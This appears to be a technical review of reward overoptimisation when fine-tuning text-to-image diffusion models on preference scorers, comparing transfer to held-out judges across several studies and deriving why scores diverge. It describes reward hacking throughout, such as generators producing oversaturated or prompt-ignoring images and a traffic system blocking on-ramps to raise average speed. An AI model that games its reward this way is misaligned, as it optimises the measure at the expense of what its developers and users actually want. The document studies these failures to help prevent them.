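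A fifth of the direct gain is still large. SDXL Base 0.9, a larger and newer generator, scores 0.2773 on the same benchmark, and training on PickScore raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's HPSv2 score by more than twice the original gap between the two. HPSv2 scores alone can't show whether the images improved that much or whether the two preference models share a weakness.

A gain that carries over to new prompts under the same judge is much weaker evidence than one that carries over to a new judge. It shows that the model did more than learn good answers to its training prompts. But if HPSv2 overrates bright colours, a generator that has learned to use them will score well on any prompt. Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic, and that a model trained on only 45 animal names applied its new style to other subjects.

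The supplement to *PRDP*, which introduces a fine-tuning method of the same name, has a larger example of prompt transfer. The training reward is a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic score, and the training prompts come from Pick-a-Pic. On unseen Pick-a-Pic prompts, the combined reward rose from 2.888 to 3.208. On the four categories of HPDv2 prompts, the gain ranged from 0.230 for photos to 0.391 for paintings. Although these gains are large and consistent across thousands of new prompts, they are not evidence about other judges, because all three scorers were part of the training reward.

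### Four scorers tested against one another

*Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a full grid for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with each scorer used in turn as the training reward, so transfer can be compared in both directions. Its method, TailorPO, is a form of direct preference optimisation that works on individual denoising steps. At each step, the generator produces two slightly cleaner versions of the same noisy image. TailorPO predicts the finished image from each, scores both predictions, and trains the generator to make the higher-scoring version more likely. The grid uses a variant, TailorPO-G, which also uses the reward's gradient to improve the higher-scoring version before training on it.

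Each model was trained on 10,000 images of common animals. The table gives average scores on the same kind of prompt, with the change from the base model in brackets. An asterisk marks the training reward.

| Training reward | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.79 | 0.65 | 27.51 | 20.20 |
| Aesthetic | 6.96 (+1.17)* | 1.04 (+0.39) | 27.63 (+0.12) | 20.34 (+0.14) |
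| ImageReward | 6.01 (+0.22) | 1.26 (+0.61)* | 28.01 (+0.50) | 20.21 (+0.01) |
| HPSv2 | 5.45 (−0.34) | 0.92 (+0.27) | 28.03 (+0.52)* | 20.04 (−0.16) |
| PickScore | 5.94 (+0.15) | 0.83 (+0.18) | 27.71 (+0.20) | 20.68 (+0.48)* |

Ten of the twelve held-out scores rose. Training on HPSv2 lowered the other two, the aesthetic score and PickScore. Ren and colleagues conclude that their method improves the model's overall ability to generate good images. When they describe the grid, they mention the gains from the other three rewards but leave out HPSv2.

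Across the twelve cells, the average share of the direct gain is 25%, close to the 21% to 23% in Clark's experiment. The shares range from −33% (trained on HPSv2, scored by PickScore) to 96% (trained on ImageReward, scored by HPSv2). The 96% is probably too high, because TailorPO without gradient guidance reached an HPSv2 score of 28.37, which the grid's HPSv2-trained model falls short of. If 28.37 is used as the direct-training score, training on ImageReward delivers 58% of the gain.

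Transfer also depends on direction. Training on PickScore raised HPSv2 by 0.20, but training on HPSv2 lowered PickScore by 0.16. These two preference models are built almost identically, so one might expect their scores to move together more reliably than those of any other pair. ImageReward has a different backbone, yet training on it transferred best to HPSv2. Overlap between their training prompts could be part of the reason, but one result can't establish that.

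Ren and colleagues sampled five images per prompt and report no confidence intervals for these scores, so small differences in the grid may not be meaningful. The rise of 0.01 in PickScore after training on ImageReward is best read as no change, and the fall of 0.16 could be partly noise.

The same experiment also lets us compare transfer to new prompts with transfer to new judges. Ren and colleagues tested the animal-trained models on 500 complex prompts from Pick-a-Pic, scoring each model with the reward it had trained on. The aesthetic score rose by 0.76, ImageReward by 0.29, HPSv2 by 0.46 and PickScore by 0.19. These gains are 65%, 48%, 88% and 40% of the gains on animals. The average, 60%, is lower than in Clark's experiment, perhaps because a list of animals is much narrower than Pick-a-Pic, but it is still more than twice the average when the judge changes.

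### Nine training rewards on one panel

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used the largest panel of judges in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, a study mainly about rule-based rewards. They wrote programs that generate prompts about coloured shapes, such as "three red circles to the left of two blue squares", and other programs that check the pixels of the resulting images without using a neural network. They used these checks as a reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, both alone and mixed with other rewards, and trained every model with Flow-GRPO for 3,000 updates.

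In the table, "easy shapes" means simple scenes, and "all shapes" also includes much more complicated ones. GenEval2 is a benchmark of prompts with several requirements each, and a vision-language model scores the resulting images. The text reward measures how accurately the image reproduces the requested words. The five-reward mixture divides its prompts equally among GenEval, GenEval2, text, PickScore and UnifiedReward, and is the only mixture that includes preference models. HPSv2.1 is an updated version of HPSv2.

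| Training reward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.841 | 0.300 | 7.689 | 0.956 | 5.517 | 0.929 | 0.636 |
| Easy shapes | 0.849 | 0.294 | 8.275 | 0.979 | 5.483 | 1.114 | 0.641 |
| All shapes | 0.847 | 0.291 | 7.997 | 0.980 | 5.472 | 1.109 | 0.636 |
| GenEval2 | 0.848 | 0.297 | 8.289 | 0.974 | 5.523 | 1.110 | 0.635 |
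| GenEval2 + easy shapes | 0.848 | 0.302 | 8.511 | 0.976 | 5.533 | 1.155 | 0.637 |
| GenEval2 + all shapes | 0.848 | 0.301 | 8.498 | 0.972 | 5.516 | 1.148 | 0.637 |
| Text | 0.844 | 0.290 | 7.601 | 0.960 | 5.477 | 0.994 | 0.633 |
| Text + easy shapes | 0.846 | 0.290 | 7.765 | 0.969 | 5.488 | 1.087 | 0.636 |
| Five rewards | 0.850* | 0.294 | 8.137 | 0.974 | 5.510 | 1.125 | 0.640* |
| Five rewards + easy shapes | 0.848* | 0.300 | 8.444 | 0.976 | 5.541 | 1.152 | 0.640* |

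Whether the fine-tuned models appear to improve depends heavily on the judge. ImageReward scores rose for all nine models, HPSv3 scores for eight, aesthetic scores for three, and HPSv2.1 scores for two. Using ImageReward as the only held-out judge would have hidden this disagreement.

HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 come from the same series, but their scores moved in opposite directions for five of the models, including the plain five-reward one. The judges may disagree, but they were also used on different prompts. Li and colleagues measured HPSv2.1 on the HPDv2 benchmark, which is mostly art and illustration, and HPSv3 on four other prompt sets, several of which test whether an image contains the right objects in the right places. A model that became better at arranging objects but worse at rendering them attractively could produce both results. One of the study's examples fits this explanation. After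 training on easy shapes, the model drew a vase as a flat, unshaded outline, which Li and colleagues connect with its lower HPSv2.1 and aesthetic scores.

The panel is less informative about transfer between preference models, because training without any preference model raised their scores almost as much. PickScore rose from 0.841 to 0.850 with the five-reward mixture, which includes PickScore, and to 0.849 with easy shapes alone. ImageReward rose by 0.196 with the mixture, 0.185 with easy shapes alone and 0.181 with GenEval2 alone. The two preference models in the mixture may still have contributed to its gain in ImageReward.

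This model never trained on PickScore, so its ImageReward gain is very unlikely to come from exploiting a weakness in PickScore. Better prompt following is a likelier explanation, since training on easy shapes also raised GenEval accuracy from 0.616 to 0.729. However, all these runs kept a KL penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without one, the ImageReward score fell by about half.

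Li and colleagues give 95% intervals for the effect of adding shapes to another reward. They have none for comparisons with the base model, for which they kept only average scores. The most useful comparison here is between the five-reward mixture with and without easy shapes:

| Judge | Change after adding easy shapes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore (training reward) | −0.0024 | −0.0041 to −0.0006 |
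| HPSv2.1 | +0.0060 | +0.0054 to +0.0066 |
| CLIPScore | +0.0023 | −0.0009 to +0.0055 |
| Aesthetic | +0.031 | +0.020 to +0.042 |
| ImageReward | +0.027 | +0.009 to +0.046 |

Adding shapes left fewer prompts for each of the original rewards, and PickScore fell slightly. But three of the four held-out scores rose by more than the choice of test prompts could easily explain. The model trained without shapes therefore had the higher training reward but did worse on most of the other measures, although both models trained for the same number of updates.

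The intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't cover variation between training runs with different random seeds, which could be larger. They still give a rough scale for comparisons that lack an interval. For example, the plain five-reward model's HPSv2.1 score is 0.006 below the base model's, about ten times the margin of error in the table, so the choice of test prompts probably doesn't explain the drop.

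### Following the scores through training

A finished checkpoint can look good because training stopped before overoptimisation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, therefore plotted a held-out score against the training reward throughout fine-tuning. They call this cross-reward generalisation. Clark and colleagues use the same phrase in an appendix, where they check HPSv2-trained models with PickScore.

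The training reward goes on the horizontal axis because some methods learn faster than others. Suppose one method has raised the aesthetic score to 8 after 50 rounds and another only to 6.5. The slower method may have the better ImageReward score just because it has changed the generator less. Comparing the two where both have an aesthetic score of 6.5 removes that advantage. As long as the curve climbs, the held-out score is improving along with the training reward, and a downturn is a sign of overoptimisation.

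Zhang and colleagues also count a slow rise in the held-out score as a sign of overoptimisation, which is harder to justify. The slope depends on the units of both scores, and a held-out score may rise slowly just because the two scorers measure different qualities. Slopes are informative when the two scorers stay the same and only the training method changes, which is how Zhang and colleagues mainly use them.

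They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three rewards, each with a different held-out judge: the aesthetic score with ImageReward, HPSv2 with PickScore, and PickScore with HPSv2. They compared AlignProp, which backpropagates the reward's gradient, with DDPO and two versions of their own policy-gradient method. Their method estimates a reward for each denoising step instead of relying only on the finished image, and it had the best held-out scores at a given level of training reward in all three pairings. They ran DDPO with 2 and with 100 updates per round, and using 100 made it learn faster but worsened the overoptimisation.

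Transfer depends on how the training is done, even with the same generator, training reward and held-out judge. A low score in one cell of Ren's grid might therefore reflect TailorPO-G as much as the scorers.

The images support the plots. Zhang and colleagues compared images from models that all scored about 7 for aesthetics. AlignProp's images all had the same painting style. DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". The images from their own method were more varied.

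They also tested new judges and new prompts together, which is stricter than testing either alone. Models trained on the aesthetic score with one list of animals generated images of eight other animals, then images for four harder prompts such as "a green colored rabbit" and "four wolves in the park". Their method again scored best with the held-out judges. These tests cover only the aesthetic reward, and a dozen prompts are too few to represent what people usually ask for.

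The clearest example of a held-out score falling below the base model's is in *PRDP*. It too trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score with 45 animal names, and it compares DDPO, which has no KL penalty, with PRDP at three penalty strengths. PRDP is based on the known optimum of the penalised objective. At that optimum, any two images $a$ and $b$ for the same prompt satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(a|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(b|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b|x)} = \frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

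The left side measures how much fine-tuning has raised the probability of $a$ relative to $b$. In practice, the method uses the probabilities of whole denoising paths. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides, and a larger $\beta$ requires a smaller change in the model.

Training lasted 250 rounds, with 512 images scored in each. The table averages 64 images for each of the 45 prompts.

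| Model | Aesthetic (training reward) | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, $\beta = 0.1$ | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, $\beta = 1$ | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, $\beta = 10$ | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO raised the aesthetic score by 4.03 and lowered both held-out scores, HPSv2 and PickScore, by more than 7%. In the units of Ren's grid, HPSv2 fell by 2.07 and PickScore by 1.66. The PickScore drop was about ten times the one Ren and colleagues saw after training on HPSv2. After DDPO training, the images looked much the same whatever the prompt. HPSv2 and PickScore probably fell so far because, unlike the aesthetic predictor, they take the prompt into account.

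At $\beta = 1$, the two held-out scores change in opposite directions, with PickScore 0.0044 above the base model and HPSv2 0.0042 below it. At $\beta = 10$, both are at least level with the base model, though the HPSv2 gain of 0.0005 is too small to mean much. The aesthetic score is still up by nearly 2 points. The penalty therefore removes about half of DDPO's gain on the training reward but avoids the drop in the held-out scores.

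These five rows are end points of separate runs, so they don't show when DDPO's held-out scores began to fall, or whether they rose first. Of the two most heavily optimised models, PRDP at $\beta = 0.1$ beats DDPO on all three scores, including the one both trained on. A higher training reward therefore doesn't always come with worse held-out scores, even when both models are clearly over-optimised.

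A more recent experiment follows preference models that do see the prompt. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, built a preference model from the network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large itself and trained it on the same mixture of human choices as HPSv3. It is slightly more accurate than HPSv3 on the HPDv3 test, at 77.6% against 76.9%. (Yang and colleagues also retested the released HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic under the official protocol. They got 65.1%, well below the 72.8% in HPSv3's own results.)

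They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on each preference model in turn, using Flow-GRPO with identical settings and a weak KL penalty. Every 60 steps, two VLM judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored images for 2,048 prompts on prompt match, visual quality, realism and detail. The averages below cover 18 checkpoints, from step 60 to step 1,080.

| Model | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
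| Base model | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained on DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

GPT-5 scored the average HPSv3-trained checkpoint below the model it started from, while Gemini scored it marginally above. The average includes good early checkpoints as well as bad late ones, so training may still have helped at some points, but a developer who stopped at an arbitrary point would have had little reason to expect an improvement.

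In the run trained on DiT-Reward, the training reward climbed from −0.94 to 5.06 and was still rising after both VLM judges' scores had peaked. By about step 1,020, Yang and colleagues could see reward hacking in both runs. Faces and objects had become stiff and frontal, invented details had accumulated, and prompts had less influence on the images. Training on HPSv3 also tended to produce excessive saturation and contrast, while training on DiT-Reward led to muted colours and stray faces.

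Yang and colleagues compared DiT-Reward and HPSv3, two preference models trained on the same labels, whose accuracies on HPDv3 differ by less than a point. Yet at all 18 checkpoints, both VLM judges gave higher overall scores to the generator trained on DiT-Reward. Accuracy on existing image pairs is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a generator is trained for a thousand steps to raise a preference model's score. DiT-Reward's advantage was mainly in realism, visual quality and detail. The generator trained on HPSv3 kept a modest advantage in prompt match, particularly late in training.

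Reward hacking can appear before step 1,000. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image from a generator trained on HPSv3 for 500 steps. The image is superficially attractive and has a high HPSv3 score, but it fails a separate checklist on prompt details and scene structure. One image can't show how common such failures are.

### How comparable are the studies?

The experiments differ so much that their numbers can't simply be pooled. The amount of training alone varies by a factor of more than 200.

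| Study | Generator | Training method | Images generated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Reward gradients | 160,000 |
| Ren and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Preference optimisation at each step | 10,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Policy gradients and reward gradients | 256 per round for the policy-gradient runs |
| *PRDP* | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DDPO and PRDP | 128,000 |
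| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | 2,304,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Flow-GRPO | About 415,000 |

Even image counts only roughly indicate how strongly a model has been optimized, since gradient methods learn more from each image and a strong KL penalty limits how far a model can change. The rise in the training reward is a better measure, at least when two studies use the same reward.

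The aesthetic score allows such a comparison. Ren and colleagues raised it by 1.17, and the held-out scores, PickScore and HPSv2, both rose slightly. With $\beta = 10$, *PRDP* raised it by 1.96, with much the same effect on the held-out scores. DDPO raised it by 4.03, and both held-out scores fell well below the base model's. The generators and methods aren't identical, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that gains from modest optimisation transfer a little, while heavy optimisation lowers the held-out scores.

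In Ren's grid, full preference models showed no transfer advantage over an aesthetic score, even though only the preference models use the prompt. Training on the aesthetic score achieved 39% of the direct gain on average across ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore. The six transfers among those three averaged 30% and included one of the grid's two falls. With so few cells and no intervals, this difference means little. Animal names are also an easy test for a reward that ignores the prompt, because the base model can already draw a cat and is unlikely to lose that ability in a short run.

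Ignoring the prompt probably matters more under heavy optimisation, where a reward that depends on the prompt should offer some protection. None of these studies optimised an aesthetic score and a full preference model equally far with the same generator, method and judges, so the size of that protection is unknown. It is incomplete, because the generators that Yang and colleagues trained on HPSv3 and DiT-Reward still drifted away from the prompt, though both rewards take it into account.

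## Why do the scores rise together and then part?

Different preference models tend to give high scores to the same base-model images, so training the generator on one of these scores also raises the others at first. But training changes the generator's images, and preference models that agreed on the old images may disagree on the new ones. A short calculation shows how this agreement determines how fast a held-out score rises or falls.

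### The rate of change is a covariance

The calculation starts from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Write $s = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimisation, so that a weaker penalty means a larger $s$. At the optimum, each image's probability is its base-model probability times $e^{s\,r(x,y)}$, rescaled so that the total is one, and $s = 0$ gives the base model itself. Let $h(x,y)$ be the held-out judge's score. Its average for a prompt is

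$$\mathbb{E}_s[h] = \frac{\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{s\,r(x,y)}\, h(x,y)}{\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{s\,r(x,y)}}$$

Differentiating either sum with respect to $s$ multiplies each term by $r(x,y)$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_s[h] = \mathbb{E}_s[r h] - \mathbb{E}_s[r]\,\mathbb{E}_s[h] = \mathrm{Cov}_s(r,h)$$

The held-out score rises while this covariance is positive and falls once it turns negative. If $r$ replaces $h$, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. The average training reward therefore keeps rising as long as the images still differ in $r$, even if their quality declines.

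The subscript $s$ means that the covariance is over images from the current model, which may look quite unlike the base model's. The covariance is also over images for a single prompt, and two preference models that favor the same generators may still give their highest scores to different images among eight pictures of the same bicycle.

Real training only approximates this optimum. DDPO, for example, has no KL penalty, so its number of updates plays roughly the role of $s$.

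The simplest case is one where the two scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_h$ and correlation $\rho$. Reweighting then shifts both averages and leaves the spreads and the correlation unchanged. The training reward rises by $s\sigma_r^2$ and the held-out score by $s\rho\sigma_r\sigma_h$. Dividing each gain by its own standard deviation gives

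$$\frac{\Delta h}{\sigma_h} = \rho\,\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r}$$

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose each judge's score is the sum of true quality, an error that both judges share, and an error of its own. The three parts are independent Gaussians with variances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so each score has a variance of 1. The covariance between the two scores comes from quality and the shared error, which makes the correlation 0.7. If training raises the reward by two units, each part of the reward rises in proportion to its variance:

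| Part of the score | Variance | Change in training reward | Change in held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.4 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Shared error | 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Training judge's own error | 0.3 | +0.6 | – |
| Held-out judge's own error | 0.3 | – | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 for each judge | +2.0 | +1.4 |

The transfer gap of 0.6 is error specific to the training judge. But 0.6 of the held-out judge's gain is also error, which the two judges share. If the judges shared no error and quality had a variance of 0.7, the held-out score would also rise by 1.4, and the whole rise would reflect better quality. The size of the held-out gain can't distinguish these cases, so it matters a great deal whether preference models share errors.

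The invented variances are plausible. For Gaussian scores with correlation $\rho$, two scorers rank a pair of images in the same order with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. Each judge's correlation with quality is $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, so it scores the better image higher 72% of the time, about as often as good preference models predict human choices.

Measured transfer is lower than in the illustration. In Ren's grid and Clark's experiment, training on a different judge raised the held-out judge's score by about a quarter as much as training on the held-out judge itself. In the Gaussian model, this fraction equals the judges' correlation $\rho$ if both runs raise their own rewards by the same number of standard deviations. So either the correlation on one generator's images is closer to 0.25 than to 0.7, or it had dropped by the end of training.

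### From a gap to a fall

The Gaussian model predicts a gap between the trained and held-out scores, but the held-out score keeps rising with training as long as the correlation stays positive and constant. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the same point about a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise. Under fairly mild assumptions about the noise, the true reward always rises with the proxy, but by less. They call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

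For the held-out score to fall, its correlation with the training score must reverse on the images that training makes common. In another invented example, the base model responds to one prompt with a dull picture 50% of the time, a good one 49% of the time and a garish one 1% of the time. The training judge scores them 0, 1 and 3, and the held-out judge scores them 0, 1 and −2.

| Strength $s$ | Share of garish pictures | Training reward | Held-out score | Correlation |
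|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 1% | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.46 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.93 | −0.55 | −0.93 |

The held-out score rises until soon after $s = 0.5$, then falls below its starting value. A test on the base model's images would have shown a fairly high correlation of 0.60, because the garish picture rarely appeared among them.

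Gao and colleagues call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, so the model may learn to reward length without limit. For images, He and colleagues describe the equivalent as leaving the reward model's trusted support. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each image reward typically covers only part of image quality. This makes image rewards especially vulnerable, because training can sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out.

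Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a correlated proxy likewise requires correlation with the true reward only on the base model's outputs. When the correlation holds within prompts, the covariance formula guarantees that the true reward rises at first, but guarantees nothing about later training. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes under normal driving. A system trained to maximise average speed had cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage never got on.

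Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. For an image generator, with $\rho$ now the proxy's correlation with the true reward $R$ under the base model, it is

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\;\chi^2(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}} - 1$ over the fine-tuned model's images. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the fine-tuned model makes images that the base model almost never would. In the Gaussian illustration, where $\rho$ is 0.63, the bound guarantees an improvement until the training reward has risen by about one standard deviation. At two standard deviations, it guarantees only that quality falls by at most 5.8 of its own standard deviations, but quality actually rises by 1.3. The bound is loose because it must also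 hold in cases like the garish picture.

The theorem suggests penalising $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with strength $\sigma_r\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, but a developer can't calculate that strength without knowing how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework. In Laidlaw's language-model experiment, the best $\chi^2$ penalty reached a true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, a small difference given the variation between runs.

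### Curves of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured the whole rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, or "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial model, the gold reward followed

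$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve is back to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The constant $b$ was smaller for larger proxies, so the gold reward fell later.

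The covariance calculation helps explain the shape. In the Gaussian model, the training gain is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations, so both scores rise in proportion to $d$, as in the $a$ term. The $b$ term then represents the loss of correlation, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.

They found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but not the gold reward. Its effect was therefore much like stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL distance than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. This makes KL a poor measure for comparing methods, and the two look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

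Later studies of language models extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's choices in place of true preferences. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the proxy. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, \mathrm{KL})}$, so optimising much beyond a KL of $\log M$ brings no benefit. They tested the data term, $\sqrt{\log M}$, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the peaks closely, although $\log M$ without the square root did almost as well for the smallest proxy. If the law held for images, collecting ten times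 as many pairs as PickScore's 583,747 would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 8%.

No one seems to have published a fit of these curves to image generators. One obstacle is computing the horizontal axis, since *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the KL divergence between two diffusion models has no closed form, only an upper bound.

*PRDP* comes closest to testing how the two scores are related, with runs at three penalty strengths. With the strongest penalty, the aesthetic score, which was the training reward, rose by 1.96 and the held-out PickScore rose by 0.0057. With the weakest penalty, the aesthetic score rose by 4.21. If PickScore had kept rising in proportion, it would have gained about 0.012 in that run, but it fell by 0.0117. These results rule out a linear relationship and fit a curve that rises and then falls, but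 three runs are too few to choose between formulas for the curve.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on CLIP alone and tracked four scores: CLIP and ICT, which measure prompt match, and HPS and HP, which measure human preference. The table gives the change in each score from the original model.

| Training step | CLIP (training reward) | ICT | HPS | HP |
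|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Scores don't always rise together before diverging. The two preference scores never rose. In the last 100 steps, CLIP gained less than one percentage point while HP lost more than three.

Ba and colleagues offer two explanations for reward hacking. One is that prompts differ in the highest reward an image can get without exploiting the reward model's errors, while the usual loss, a constant $C$ minus the reward, sets the same target for all of them. A badly chosen $C$ can't be the cause by itself, because a constant has no effect on the gradient. A more convincing version, without $C$, is that once a prompt's images are about as good as the generator can make them, most of the remaining differences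 in score are errors, and further training can only amplify those.

Their other explanation is that weak preference models are easier to exploit. On their test data, CLIP predicted 60.3% of human choices and HPS 72.9%, compared with 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP. That fits the covariance argument, though accuracy alone was a poor guide in Yang's experiment.

### Dividing by a small standard deviation

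Some features of the training method may make the breakdown happen sooner. Researchers disagree about which matter most. *NormGuard* (2026) lists fixes aimed at several, including unstable updates, sharp reward landscapes and scoring images one at a time.

One possible cause is Flow-GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, which gives trivial differences in score as much weight as real ones. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this illusory advantage and argues that it is a root cause of reward hacking, because preference models often give similar images nearly identical scores. In the paper's runs on FLUX.1-dev, training on HPSv2 oversaturated the images, and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark.

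Dividing by the spread of the scores, $\sigma$, replaces $s$ with $s/\sigma$ in the formula for the optimum. Optimisation is therefore strongest on prompts where the preference model gives the images nearly equal scores, and it gets stronger as training makes the images more alike. In the run where the spread of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82, $1/\sigma$ grew by 30%.

But the division leads to a fall only when the tiny differences have a consistent cause. If a preference model always scores the slightly darker of two similar images a hundredth of a point higher, the division turns that small bias into a full-sized push towards darker images. If the differences were pure noise, they would push the generator in a different direction each time and mostly cancel out.

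To fix this, Wang and colleagues have a vision-language model compare every pair of images in a group of eight, and they use each image's win rate as its reward. They still divide by the standard deviation, now of the win rates. When the comparisons give a consistent ranking, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The top image then gets an advantage of about 1.5 even if all eight images are nearly identical, so the method doesn't shrink the update when the differences are trivial. Any benefit has to come from fewer mistakes on close pairs, which they also give as a reason for using comparisons.

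Pref-GRPO produced the best scores in the paper's tests. On ImageReward, which was held out from training, the base model scored 1.27, compared with 1.38 after training on UnifiedReward and 1.44 after training with Pref-GRPO. But Pref-GRPO used a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, as its pairwise judge, so the gain may come from a better judge and not from the use of win rates. Removing the division while keeping the same judge would be a cleaner test of the argument. The held-out scores also didn't reflect the visible damage, since even the oversaturated HPSv2-trained model beat the base model on ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic score.

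### Sharp directions in the scorer

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a change too small for people to notice makes a classifier give the wrong answer. They suspect that a preference model is least reliable where its score is sharp, meaning that tiny changes to the pixels alter it a lot. They measure sharpness as the largest drop in score within a small distance $\delta$ of the image:

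$$S = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\,r(y) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\delta} r(y+\epsilon)\Big]$$

In practice, they approximate the minimum by taking one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked image sharpness throughout. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is weak evidence that sharpness caused those scores to fall, because anything that grows steadily during training will correlate negatively with a falling score.

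Their method, RSA-FT, is a better test because it changes the sharpness directly. Before scoring an image, it shifts the image slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and makes a similar small change to the generator's weights. An image whose high score depends on an exact pattern of pixels loses that score after the shift, so training no longer favours it. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 benchmark, with HPSv2 as the training reward.

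| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp + RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV + RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL + RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

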